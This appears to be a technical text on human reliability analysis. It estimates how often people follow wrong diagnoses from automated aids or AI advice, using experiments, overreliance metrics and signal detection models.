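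Bahner and colleagues also let some participants experience the alarm missing faults during training. These participants later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors. They had learned to distrust the alarm when it was silent, but not to be more careful with its diagnoses. An analyst who lowers the omission HEP because operators have seen the aid miss events should therefore not lower the commission HEP for the same reason.

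These rates count only the first repair order. After a wrong repair, the warning light stayed red, so a student could notice the mistake and try again. A risk model for a similar plant therefore needs a separate term for recovery.

The participants in Manzey's experiments were engineering students with only a few hours of practice. Licensed operators know their plant much better, which should help them recognize a reading that doesn't fit. But they may also have worked with an aid for years without seeing it fail, and Manzey and colleagues caution that a few hours in a laboratory cannot reproduce effects that build up over months and years. The low error rates of the Korean reactor operators described earlier cannot be used instead, because they cover routine actions, not occasions when an aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

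### Checking the readings and following the aid anyway

In the first experiment, students completed an average of 93.5% of the necessary checking steps while the aid was working properly. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 students (43%) followed it. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and the other seven had checked incompletely.

The students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed it spent about the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues inferred that the students who followed it were looking at the readings without taking them in. But the longer looks may be a result of catching the error rather than the cause, since a student who notices that a number doesn't fit will naturally stop to look at it.

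The second experiment tested the idea by stopping the simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asking what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed it, including two who had met an earlier failure:

| What the student did | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
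| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much lower, but the aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow. Similarly, pilots who had shut down a healthy engine remembered signs of fire that had not been there. In both cases, the mistake may have occurred at the time or in memory. General forgetfulness is a poor explanation, because only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall the readings they had checked.

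On these numbers, people rarely see the contradictory evidence and then decide to discount it. The one student who did so could not clearly explain why. But the students had trained thoroughly, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Where the evidence is ambiguous, as in a mammogram or a patient's history, people who notice a conflict can more easily decide that the aid is probably right.

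### What would prevent each kind of error

If people don't check a diagnosis, the obvious remedy is to require checks or make them easier. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a check took two readings, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% when it also required control actions. The group with the most automated aid skipped the most steps on the complex faults, usually the control actions. Placing the relevant readings next to the diagnosis, or having the system run the distinguishing test, should therefore help most with complex faults.

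Forcing a complete check has a limited effect, however. If every student in the first experiment had opened all the necessary readings, that could have prevented at most the seven errors that followed an incomplete check, lowering the commission rate from 0.43 to no less than 0.26. An analyst should not give full credit for a procedure that requires operators to open a screen or tick a box, because 11 students opened all the necessary readings and still ordered the wrong repair.

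People who look at a reading without taking it in need a task that they can't complete without using it. For example, the system could require the operator to type in the nitrogen flow, or the aid could display the flow expected if its diagnosis is correct, so that the operator can compare the two values. Manzey and colleagues did not test either measure, so an estimate that relies on one needs a trial with wrong diagnoses to measure how much it lowers the error rate.

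Neither measure would help much when a person sees the conflict and still sides with the aid. That person needs information for weighing the two sources, such as the sensor's error rate and the aid's error rate on this type of fault, and the authority to act against the aid. Such cases may be a small part of the commission HEP in a plant with clear readings, but the estimate of one in 11 is too imprecise (exact interval 0.002 to 0.41) for an analyst to leave them out.

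## Overreliance rates in human-computer interaction experiments

Manzey and colleagues trained each student for a day before testing commission errors. Researchers in human-computer interaction mostly skip the training and test far more people. They recruit participants through online platforms such as Prolific, pay each a small flat sum, and ask them to make a series of short decisions with advice from an AI that is right a set percentage of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. The average sample was 309 people, and 20 of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers.

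Human-computer interaction researchers seldom use the term "commission error". Their usual term is overreliance, which *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines as the share of decisions that match the AI's among those where the AI is wrong. This rate can serve as a human error probability (HEP) for commission errors because its denominator includes only decisions where such an error was possible. Many experiments, however, define overreliance more narrowly.

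### Two designs, several numbers

Some experiments show the advice together with the question. Others ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let the person revise. Raees and Papangelis found the second design in 20 of their 22 experiments and the first in four. These counts overlap because a few experiments used both.

When participants see the AI's advice immediately, researchers can only count how many answers match the wrong advice. Asking for an answer before showing the advice also lets them see who changed their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person abandons a correct first answer (a negative consultation), because nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that agreed with what they already thought. Someone who starts with a wrong answer, sees the same answer from the AI and keeps it is therefore counted as overreliant when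 advice is shown immediately, but not under this definition.

An invented example shows how far the numbers can diverge. Suppose 200 people each make 20 yes-or-no decisions and the AI is wrong on five of them, which gives 1,000 opportunities for a commission error. Before seeing the AI's advice, people get 35% of these wrong, so 650 first answers are right and 350 are wrong. After seeing it, 250 of the 650 switch to the wrong answer, and all 350 stay wrong.

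| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the wrong advice | 600 / 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Switches, among correct first answers | 250 / 650 | 0.38 |
| Switches, among all wrong advice | 250 / 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Switches, among all decisions | 250 / 4,000 | 0.06 |

The HEP for the failure event "person gives the wrong answer, given wrong advice" is 0.60. An experiment that shows the advice at once would also produce 0.60, provided that answering before seeing the advice does not change what people do. Some papers report "relative self-reliance", the share of correct first answers that people keep after seeing wrong advice. Here it is 0.62, which is 1 minus the switching rate of 0.38.

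Experiments measure "overreliance" in such different ways that an average of their published rates would have no clear meaning. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

### Correcting for chance agreement

In the example, 350 of the 600 matches would have happened without any AI. When a question has only two possible answers, everyone who errs alone agrees with the wrong advice, including people who ignore it. To separate the two groups, suppose that a share d of people defer to the AI and the rest answer as they would have alone. Then

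observed agreement = d + (1 − d) × m

d = (observed agreement − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the rate at which people without the AI give the same wrong answer. With two options, m is simply the unaided error rate, and d = (0.60 − 0.35) / 0.65 = 0.38. This equals the switching rate in the table, so the correction makes an advice-at-once experiment comparable with an answer-first one, as long as the first has an unaided group.

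With more options, wrong answers spread out and m shrinks. If the 35% of answers that were wrong fell evenly on three wrong options, m would be 0.12. Errors rarely fall evenly, so it is better to measure m, as the trial with Spanish family doctors did. That trial's rates were 0.57 when the AI's diagnosis was shown and 0.40 when it was hidden, so the corrected deference rate is about 0.28.

The baseline has to come from the cases the AI gets wrong, because those are often hard for people too. If people in the example err on only 15% of all 20 decisions, using that figure for m would raise the deference estimate from 0.38 to 0.53.

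The corrected rate is useful for applying a result to a different task, though it does not replace the HEP in a risk model. If unaided people err on 10% of the relevant cases in the new task, the deference formula gives an HEP of 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.10, or about 0.45. Adding the example's excess to the 10% instead gives 0.35, and multiplying the 10% by the example's ratio gives 0.17. Unlike those two methods, the deference formula cannot produce a probability above 1. But it assumes that people defer just as often on an easier task, which is doubtful, so 0.45 is probably too high.

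### Wrong answers from a language model

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their language model almost always got wrong.

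In the last two experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Participants had to request the advice in one of these experiments and saw it automatically in the other. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the published shares of correct and withheld answers.

| Advice | Payment for accuracy | Withheld, without AI → with AI | Wrong, without AI → with AI |
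|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% → 2% | 40% → 87% |
| On request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 32% → 76% |
| Automatic | No | 35% → 1% | 38% → 92% |
| Automatic | Yes | 39% → 7% | 34% → 79% |

Requiring people to ask for the advice made little difference, because they still asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions without payment and 4.5 with payment.

As with the mammogram categories, the wrong answers set only an upper limit on the commission rate. The correct answers are a better measure of deference. Without payment, they fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, a loss of about two-thirds. In the three experiments that offered payment, the loss was between 41% and 48%. Paying even ten cents a question evidently reduced deference considerably, which is a reason to suspect that experiments with no stakes overstate it.

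Two-option experiments force everyone to choose, so they miss the other change, which is in how often people withhold an answer. At work, "I don't know" often leads to a second opinion or another test. A person who stops saying it is more likely to make an error and loses a chance of recovery. Checking people's confidence would not reveal the problem either. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 30 out of 100 for people without the AI and 76 for those with it.

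Film trivia questions, unlike most safety tasks, come with no information for checking the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants consulted other sources.

### When correcting the AI takes effort

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, reports an experiment in which the 2,784 participants did have the evidence in front of them. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. They scored the judgments on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

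The rate at which people accepted wrong figures depended heavily on the type of error. They accepted 18% of figures with a typing error, such as two swapped digits, and about 23% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the accounting rules, they accepted 69%. If the four wrong figures included one typing error, one wrong year, one wrong category and one rule error, the overall rate would be about 0.33, but an analyst would do better to use the rate for the kind of error a real system makes.

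Trust in the AI may explain little of the 69%. On another table that required knowledge of the rules, the AI's figure was correct, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Participants who were deferring to the AI would have accepted that figure too. More likely, many participants did not understand the rules and would have made errors without the AI, but the experiment had no unaided group to confirm this, so the chance correction cannot be applied.

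Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because the drop in needless rejections outweighed the extra errors they let through. The difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics.

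When the AI is nearly always right, requiring extra work to reject its output will prevent needless rejections in many cases and add commission errors in a few. Overall accuracy can then rise while the HEP gets worse, so anyone monitoring a real system by overall accuracy may miss the problem. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's output and another correct what the first group flags, so that nobody saves effort by agreeing with the AI.

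A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, unlike the ten-cent payments in the film experiments. One likely reason is that few participants could win the bonus, whereas each film answer gained or lost money. The film participants could also protect themselves by withholding an answer or relying on their own memory, while Beck's participants could not have learned the accounting rules by trying harder.

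Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of thinking against the value of a correct answer, and rely less on an AI when checking an email to their boss for unprofessional language than when judging the mood of a tweet. A human error probability (HEP) from an online experiment therefore depends on the effort of checking and the consequences of an error in that experiment, and both usually differ at work.

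### Explanations and answering first

There is little evidence that explanations reduce overreliance, although they should make an aid's advice easier to check. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on similar examples or on the most influential features as having no effect on appropriate reliance, and they note that explanations have often increased overreliance. *From Text to Trust* tested a language model's written analysis of the decision, shown either all at once or piece by piece. Neither version significantly changed accuracy or reliance compared with no analysis. An analyst therefore has no good reason to lower a commission HEP merely because the aid provides explanations.

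Raees and Papangelis are more positive about cognitive forcing, meaning design features that make people think before they can accept advice. One such feature is asking people for their own answer first. Most of the 22 experiments did this because their measures required a first answer, so their overreliance rates may be too low for a product that shows its advice immediately. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, also report that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view.

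The size of the effect of advice order is uncertain, since order made little difference to the radiologists in Pesapane's study. An analyst can avoid having to estimate it by taking the human error probability (HEP) from an experiment that shows advice in the same order as the real system.

### Crowd workers and people doing their own jobs

Ziadeh and Knoche argue that much of the automation bias in the literature arises because crowd workers on a flat fee earn nothing extra by checking carefully and often judge matters they know little about. They counted nine studies of AI-assisted analysis that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks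 and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs.

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a count of a few studies, and the groups add up to ten rather than nine. Studies of experts also tend to be small, so they can easily miss a real effect. Many of the studies that found bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a diagnosis, so the task may explain part of what Ziadeh and Knoche attribute to the participants.

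*The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants in a range of professional roles judged possible errors in data. When the evidence strongly contradicted the automation, the rate at which they switched to its answer did not exceed the researchers' threshold for a rare error, but this does not show that such switches are rare.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides evidence against the survey's explanation. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, which made it clear that the fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. A label attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI.

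When teachers saw a suggested grade of 5 for work whose fair grade was 8, their own grades were off by an average of 1.58 points if the suggestion was labeled as an AI's and 1.38 if it was labeled as a colleague's. Accepting the 5 would have put them off by 3 points, so the same averages would result if about 53% of teachers had kept the AI's grade, 46% had kept the colleague's, and the rest had corrected it to 8. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the error by 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

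The teachers only partly corrected an obvious error in a task that is a routine part of their job, though most of the effect came from having any proposed grade at all. The experiment was a survey in which the reward was a €0.50 charity donation and no real student was affected. Some teachers may also have departed from the "fair" grade on purpose, since several commented that grading should take illness or family circumstances into account.

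In the clinician studies, radiologists and radiographers followed many wrong suggestions on images like those they read at work. These results are less consistent with the idea that automation bias mostly reflects carelessness among crowd workers.

Online experiments can also underestimate overreliance. Crowd workers have only one task on the screen, and Parasuraman's participants missed most of the automation's failures only when they had other tasks to do. Beck's participants saw wrong figures in more than half of the scored tables, and people who see an AI fail that often have more reason to doubt it than an operator whose aid has been right for months.

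For a control room or a hospital ward, an analyst should prefer even a small experiment with the actual users over a precise rate from thousands of crowd workers. The large experiments are more useful for comparing conditions, such as whether people have to type a correction, because low pay and unfamiliarity affect both groups alike. The size of the difference may still not carry over to professionals, who may be willing to do the extra typing because they must answer for the result.

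## Using signal detection theory to separate the sources of error

A person can miss an event because it looks like a non-event, or because they demand very strong evidence before acting. The miss rate alone cannot separate these causes, so signal detection theory, a 1940s mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, also uses the rate at which the person responds when nothing is wrong.

### Sensitivity and criterion

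The theory represents each case by one number, which is how strong the evidence for an event seems to the person. Across non-events, this number is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across events, it follows the same distribution shifted up by d' ("d prime"), the person's sensitivity. At a d' of 0 the person is guessing, and at 5 they can avoid almost all errors.

The person responds whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off:

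miss rate = Φ(cut-off − d')

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(cut-off)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Someone with a d' of 2 and a cut-off of 2.1 misses 54% of events and responds to 2% of non-events. Someone with a d' of 1 and a cut-off of 1.1 also misses 54% of events, but responds to 14% of non-events.

Researchers work backward from observed rates. If z is the inverse of Φ and the hit rate is the share of events the person catches, then

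d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two distributions. It is positive when the cut-off is strict and negative when it is lenient.

### What an ideal user would do

An event is more likely when an aid gives an alert and less likely when it doesn't, so a person should need less evidence of their own to act after an alert and more without one. Robinson and Sorkin described aided decisions this way in 1985, in what they called the contingent criterion model.

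Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the rule for the best setting. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, and the person's evidence is independent of the aid's, it amounts to

cut-off = d'/2 + ln(odds of non-event to event, given the aid's output) / d'

Suppose events occur in 10% of cases and the person has a d' of 2. The aid detects 90% of events and gives false alerts on 5% of non-events. In 1,000 cases, it alerts on 90 events and 45 non-events, and gives no alert on 10 events and 855 non-events.

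| Situation | Odds of non-event to event | Ideal cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 900 / 100 = 9 | 2.10 |
| Aid alerts | 45 / 90 = 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Aid is silent | 855 / 10 = 85.5 | 3.22 |

Putting these cut-offs into the two formulas for error rates gives:

| Error | Working unaided | Ideal user of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: missing an event the aid missed | 54% | 89% |
| Commission: responding to a false alert | 2% | 26% |
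| Override: rejecting a correct alert | – | 9% |
| All misses | 54% | 17% |
| All false alarms | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The total falls from 70 errors per 1,000 cases to 29. Following the aid blindly would produce 55.

The ideal user's omission rate of 0.89 is higher than any in the studies described so far, and it comes from using a good aid well. A high omission rate therefore does not by itself show that people are biased. Bias here means setting the cut-offs in a different place from the ideal user. The HEP for the risk model is still 0.89.

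A user could lower the rate by keeping the unaided cut-off of 2.10 whenever the aid was silent. They would then catch about 3.5 more of the ten events the aid missed, but would raise about 15 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

### When misses cost more than false alarms

In safety work, a miss is often much worse than a false alarm. If it is C times as bad, every cut-off in the example falls by ln(C)/d'.

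| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Omission | Commission | Override | Unaided misses | Unaided false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

At a ratio of 100, the ideal user acts on 95% of false alerts. The pilots who all shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning may have been closer to this benchmark than their error rate suggests. However, they could also have idled the engine, an option that a two-response model leaves out.

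An analyst can seldom establish the true cost ratio, but the ideal gap between the two cut-offs does not depend on it. The costs move both cut-offs by the same amount, so the gap stays at 2.57 in all three rows. Meyer and Kuchar therefore divide the gap a person leaves between the cut-offs by the ideal gap, which follows from the aid's error rates and the person's d'. A ratio below 1 means that the person gives the aid too little weight, and a ratio above 1 means too much.

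### Compliance and reliance

The gap has two parts, because people can respond to alerts and to silence differently. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls them compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as an alert directs, and reliance is refraining from action or precautions while there is no alert. Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors. Experimenters can measure both as shifts from the unaided cut-off:

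compliance = unaided cut-off − cut-off after an alert

reliance = cut-off after silence − unaided cut-off

In the example, ideal compliance is 1.45 and ideal reliance is 1.13.

The ideal shifts depend on which errors the aid tends to make. If the designers lowered the example aid's alarm threshold so that it caught 98% of events, it would also raise false alerts on about 19% of non-events. With equal costs, an ideal user would then follow only 10% of false alerts instead of 26%, and would miss 97% of unflagged events instead of 89%. The 68 participants in the drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues shifted in the same direction, complying more with an aid prone to misses and relying more on one prone to false alarms.

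Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured both shifts in 80 students. The students sorted simulated products as intact or faulty by the length of bars on a screen, and half the products were faulty. Working alone, they had a d' of about 1.8. They then worked with an aid whose advice was right either 90% of the time (the good aid) or 70% of the time (the poor aid). Half of each group learned after every decision whether it had been correct. The ideal values below are calculated from the students' unaided d' and the aids' accuracy.

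| Aid | Feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Ideal for each | d' with the aid | Ideal d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Good | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Poor | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Poor | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Without feedback, students gave the good aid too little weight. The poor aid made them perform worse than they had alone, which Wiczorek and Meyer attribute to the students using it too much. But the average shifts were close to ideal or below it, so excessive shifts cannot be the whole explanation. The students may have looked at the bars less carefully once they had an aid, or followed its advice on some trials whatever the bars showed. It is also possible that some students shifted far too much and others barely shifted, which would not be visible in the averages.

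A useless warning gives the clearest test of bias because the ideal shift in response criterion is zero. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Joachim Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment in which students kept responding to such a warning throughout the session. They found it especially hard to ignore when it was integrated with the display they were judging.

### How far people fall short of the ideal

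*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments with 113 people. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, with and without an aid they knew to be right 93% of the time. Their hit and false-alarm rates correspond to an accuracy of about 84% alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by always accepting the aid's judgment.

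With orange treated as the signal, the ideal criterion was −1.19 when the aid indicated orange and +1.19 when it indicated blue. Participants averaged −0.54 and +0.60, about half the ideal shift. With these average criteria and a d' of 2.2, which the ideal values imply, a person would follow the aid about 30% of the time when it was wrong and reject it about 5% of the time when it was right. For an ideal user, the rates would be 54% and 1%. Participants' actual accuracy was somewhat lower than their average criteria imply, presumably because they varied in ability and in how far they shifted.

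By this measure, the participants underused the aid, so their error rate when it was wrong was lower than it would have been with appropriate use. Neither offering points for accuracy nor showing the strength of the aid's evidence on each trial made a clear difference, and participants seem to have ignored the information about evidence strength. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, also tried presenting the aid's judgments in other formats, but this did not improve how people used them.

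Other experiments have produced the same pattern. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people very inefficiently used an aid for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions in which an ideal user would rely on the aid most.

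These results seem to contradict the flight experiments, in which students followed most of an aid's wrong directives. The difference is partly due to the quality of the person's own evidence. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and missed 3% of the critical events without the aid. Assuming the aid and event rate from the worked example, someone with a d' of 5 would miss about 2% of events when working alone and, with ideal use of the aid, about 5% of the events it missed. The students missed 41% of the events the aid missed. Sensible use of a good aid cannot plausibly explain a rate that high when the gauges are so easy to read, although students who were busy with the joystick may not have read them.

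### Shifting the cut-off or deferring at random

Bartlett and McCarley also fitted competing models to their data. In one, people shift their criterion after hearing from the aid, but not far enough. In the other, they form their own judgment and, when the aid disagrees, defer to it with a fixed probability. The two models fitted almost equally well, scoring 2375 and 2374 on a measure where lower is better and a difference of three or more counts as considerable evidence. Bartlett and McCarley lean toward the first because the second fits only if people's probabilities of deferring are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

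The choice between assuming a fixed criterion and assuming a fixed rate of deference matters when an analyst applies an HEP to an easier task. Suppose clearer displays raise d' from 2.2 to 4 for the person who follows 29% of false alerts. If the criterion stays at −0.54, the rate falls to about 7%, because strong evidence outweighs the aid's advice. If the person instead defers on a fixed share of cases, as the deference formula for online experiments assumes, the rate falls only to about 19%.

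Lyell's prescribing experiment allows a rough test on a more realistic task. Without software, the medical students stopped 51% of dangerous prescriptions and needlessly withheld 7% of safe drugs, which gives a d' of 1.5. After a correct alert, they stopped about 92% of dangerous prescriptions. If a shift in criterion alone had produced the 92%, they would have withheld 45% of the safe drugs that triggered a false alert, but they withheld 64%. If deferring on a fixed share of cases had alone produced the 64%, they would have stopped only 81% of dangerous prescriptions after a correct alert.

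The students' behavior falls between the two models. Their d' was about 1.0 after an alert, so they seem to have become worse at distinguishing safe drugs from dangerous ones, perhaps because some of them stopped checking. Pooling students with different criteria also lowers the apparent d', so part of the drop may be an artifact. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment in which people may instead have examined the evidence more carefully after an alert.

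When errors rise because the criterion has shifted, people need better information about how often the aid is right, whereas a loss of sensitivity calls for measures that make them examine the evidence. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* shows that criterion and sensitivity can change separately. An aid shifted the response bias of certified screeners and novices by similar amounts, but significantly improved only the novices' detection. The difference in benefit between the groups just missed significance.

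### Telling good advice from bad

The same mathematics can also describe how people judge whether the advice is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. They analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when that answer was right and 20% when it was wrong.

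These averages correspond to a d' of about 0.4, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad, and a criterion of about +0.6, which means they were reluctant to change their minds. The 20% is a rate of negative consultation among people who started with the right answer, so it is lower than the commission HEP.

Only better discrimination (a higher d') can reduce commission and override errors at the same time, and explanations did not reliably improve discrimination. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in people's d' or criterion across 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers.

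### What the method needs

An analyst needs four rates to fit the contingent criterion model: how often people respond to events and to non-events after an alert, and how often they respond to each after silence. Most automation-bias experiments report only some of these rates. For example, to tell whether the AI made the mammogram readers in the study by Taib and colleagues stricter or less perceptive, an analyst would need to know how often they recalled healthy women whose images had no marks, but the study included only six such women.

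Sensitivity is also hard to estimate from a small number of automation failures. Nine of Skitka's students followed all six wrong directives, and the z-score of a rate of 1 is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds one half to the number of responses and one to the number of opportunities, which turns 6 out of 6 into 6.5 / 7, or 0.93. With so few opportunities, the correction itself largely determines d', so it is better to estimate sensitivity from more cases.

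### Where the model breaks down

Events the aid misses are often harder for the person than other events, but the worked example assumes they are not. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong and one unaided person was right, a second unaided person was right only 47% of the time. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second was right 71% of the time.

Suppose the person in the example has a d' of only 1 on the events the aid misses and does not know it. With the same cut-offs as before, they would miss 86% of those events alone and 99% with the aid. An analyst who compared the 99% with the benchmark of 89% would wrongly conclude that the person relied on the aid too much. Measuring the person's unaided miss rate on the events the aid misses would reveal the mistake.

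Events may also vary more than non-events, as tumors vary more than healthy tissue. If the standard deviation for events is 1.5 instead of 1, the ideal omission rate in the example falls from 89% to 79%. Researchers can check for unequal spread by asking participants for confidence ratings, which show how hits and false alarms change together across several cut-offs.

Diagnosis among many options does not fit a single scale of evidence, because one cut-off cannot represent a choice between, for example, six conditions. The signal detection model can still describe a narrower yes-or-no question, such as whether to order an urgent test.

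The hardest failure to detect is not looking at the evidence. In the model, everyone examines the evidence and then applies a cut-off. Suppose someone ignores 76% of the cases on which the aid is silent and judges the rest as if there were no aid. They miss 89% of the events the aid missed, the same as the ideal user. They differ only in false alarms, raising about four per 1,000 silent cases, including those they ignore, while the ideal user raises fewer than one. An experiment of ordinary size could not detect that difference. Eye tracking or a log of opened readings could distinguish the two users, although how often a person ought to look depends on how much looking interferes with their other tasks.

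## Adjusting for the aid's reliability, the rarity of its failures and its degree of automation

In the experiments described so far, the aid usually failed in 5% to 50% of cases, whereas an aid in service may fail once in hundreds or thousands of cases. An analyst who takes an HEP from one of these experiments therefore has to decide whether it is too high or too low for the real system. That decision depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse.

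The first quantity is the aid's long-run reliability. The second, failure prevalence in the session, can be quite different, because researchers can take software that is nearly always right and select cases on which it fails. Taib and colleagues did this by including 14 cancers that the AI had missed among 40. The third is how many failures a person has already seen, including any from years of using the aid at work. A radiologist who trusts a good aid and then meets a session full of its mistakes may act on the old experience, the new experience or a mixture.

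### A higher HEP with less harm

As an aid improves, people have less reason to check it, so the HEP can rise while the number of errors falls. The ideal user from the signal detection example shows this effect when only the aid's miss rate changes. Events again occur in 10% of cases, the aid gives false alerts on 5% of non-events, the person has a d' of 2, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

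| Share of events the aid misses | HEP(omission) | Omission errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23 | 11.6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.1 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the HEP more than quadruples, while omission errors fall by a factor of more than 100. An analyst who used the HEP of 0.23 for the best aid would underestimate its omission errors by a factor of four.

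An HEP cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by at most a factor of 1/HEP. If the omission HEP is now 0.4, an aid that misses events less than 40% as often will reduce omission errors however careless people become. This assumes that the events the new aid misses are no more dangerous than those the old aid missed.

The guarantee is weak when the HEP starts near zero. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule for when a person should check an alert against the true state of the world. Applied to silence, it says that checking pays if

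P(event, given silence) × loss from missing it > cost of a check

Suppose missing an event is 500 times as bad as having to make a check, and a check always reveals the event. If an aid fails to report an event in one of every 100 silences, a sensible person checks every time and misses nothing. If a better aid fails in only one of every 1,000 silences, the same person stops checking and misses every event the aid misses. Omission errors rise from zero to one per 1,000 silences. The person is still better off, because they skip 1,000 checks and the one miss is only as bad as 500, but a regulator who counts only accidents would see the new aid as worse.

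Harm can also rise when an aid deteriorates unannounced. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation and note that operators must infer the change from sparse errors while they keep working. Suppose the aid's miss rate in the table drifts from 1% to 10% and the user does not notice. The HEP stays at 0.89, and omission errors reach 8.9 per 1,000 cases, compared with 5.3 for a user who knows about the change.

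### How people respond to reliability

Real people also check reliable aids less. In 1993 Patricia May, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman found that participants caught a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson again found that participants detected failures poorly when the automation's reliability was constantly high.

Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, used reliability levels closer to those of real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching automated displays for failures. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which kept getting worse with experience when the systems were highly reliable. The decline was larger when more complex displays made monitoring harder. One of the two experiments, which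 Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later published in a journal, tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions.

Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies estimates the size of the response. In these studies, people did another task while using the aid, and could follow it, ignore it or, in some cases, check it against a display of the true state. Someone who follows an alert without checking it cannot tell whether it is false, so reasonable estimates in such tasks are the rate of unchecked compliance for the commission HEP and the rate of unchecked reliance on the aid's silence for the omission HEP.

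Unchecked compliance rose by 7.4 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of correct alerts, while checking fell by 5.2 points. Unchecked reliance rose by 8.9 points for every ten-point increase in the share of correct silences, while checking fell by 9.0 points. The first checking slope comes from only three articles and the second from only two.

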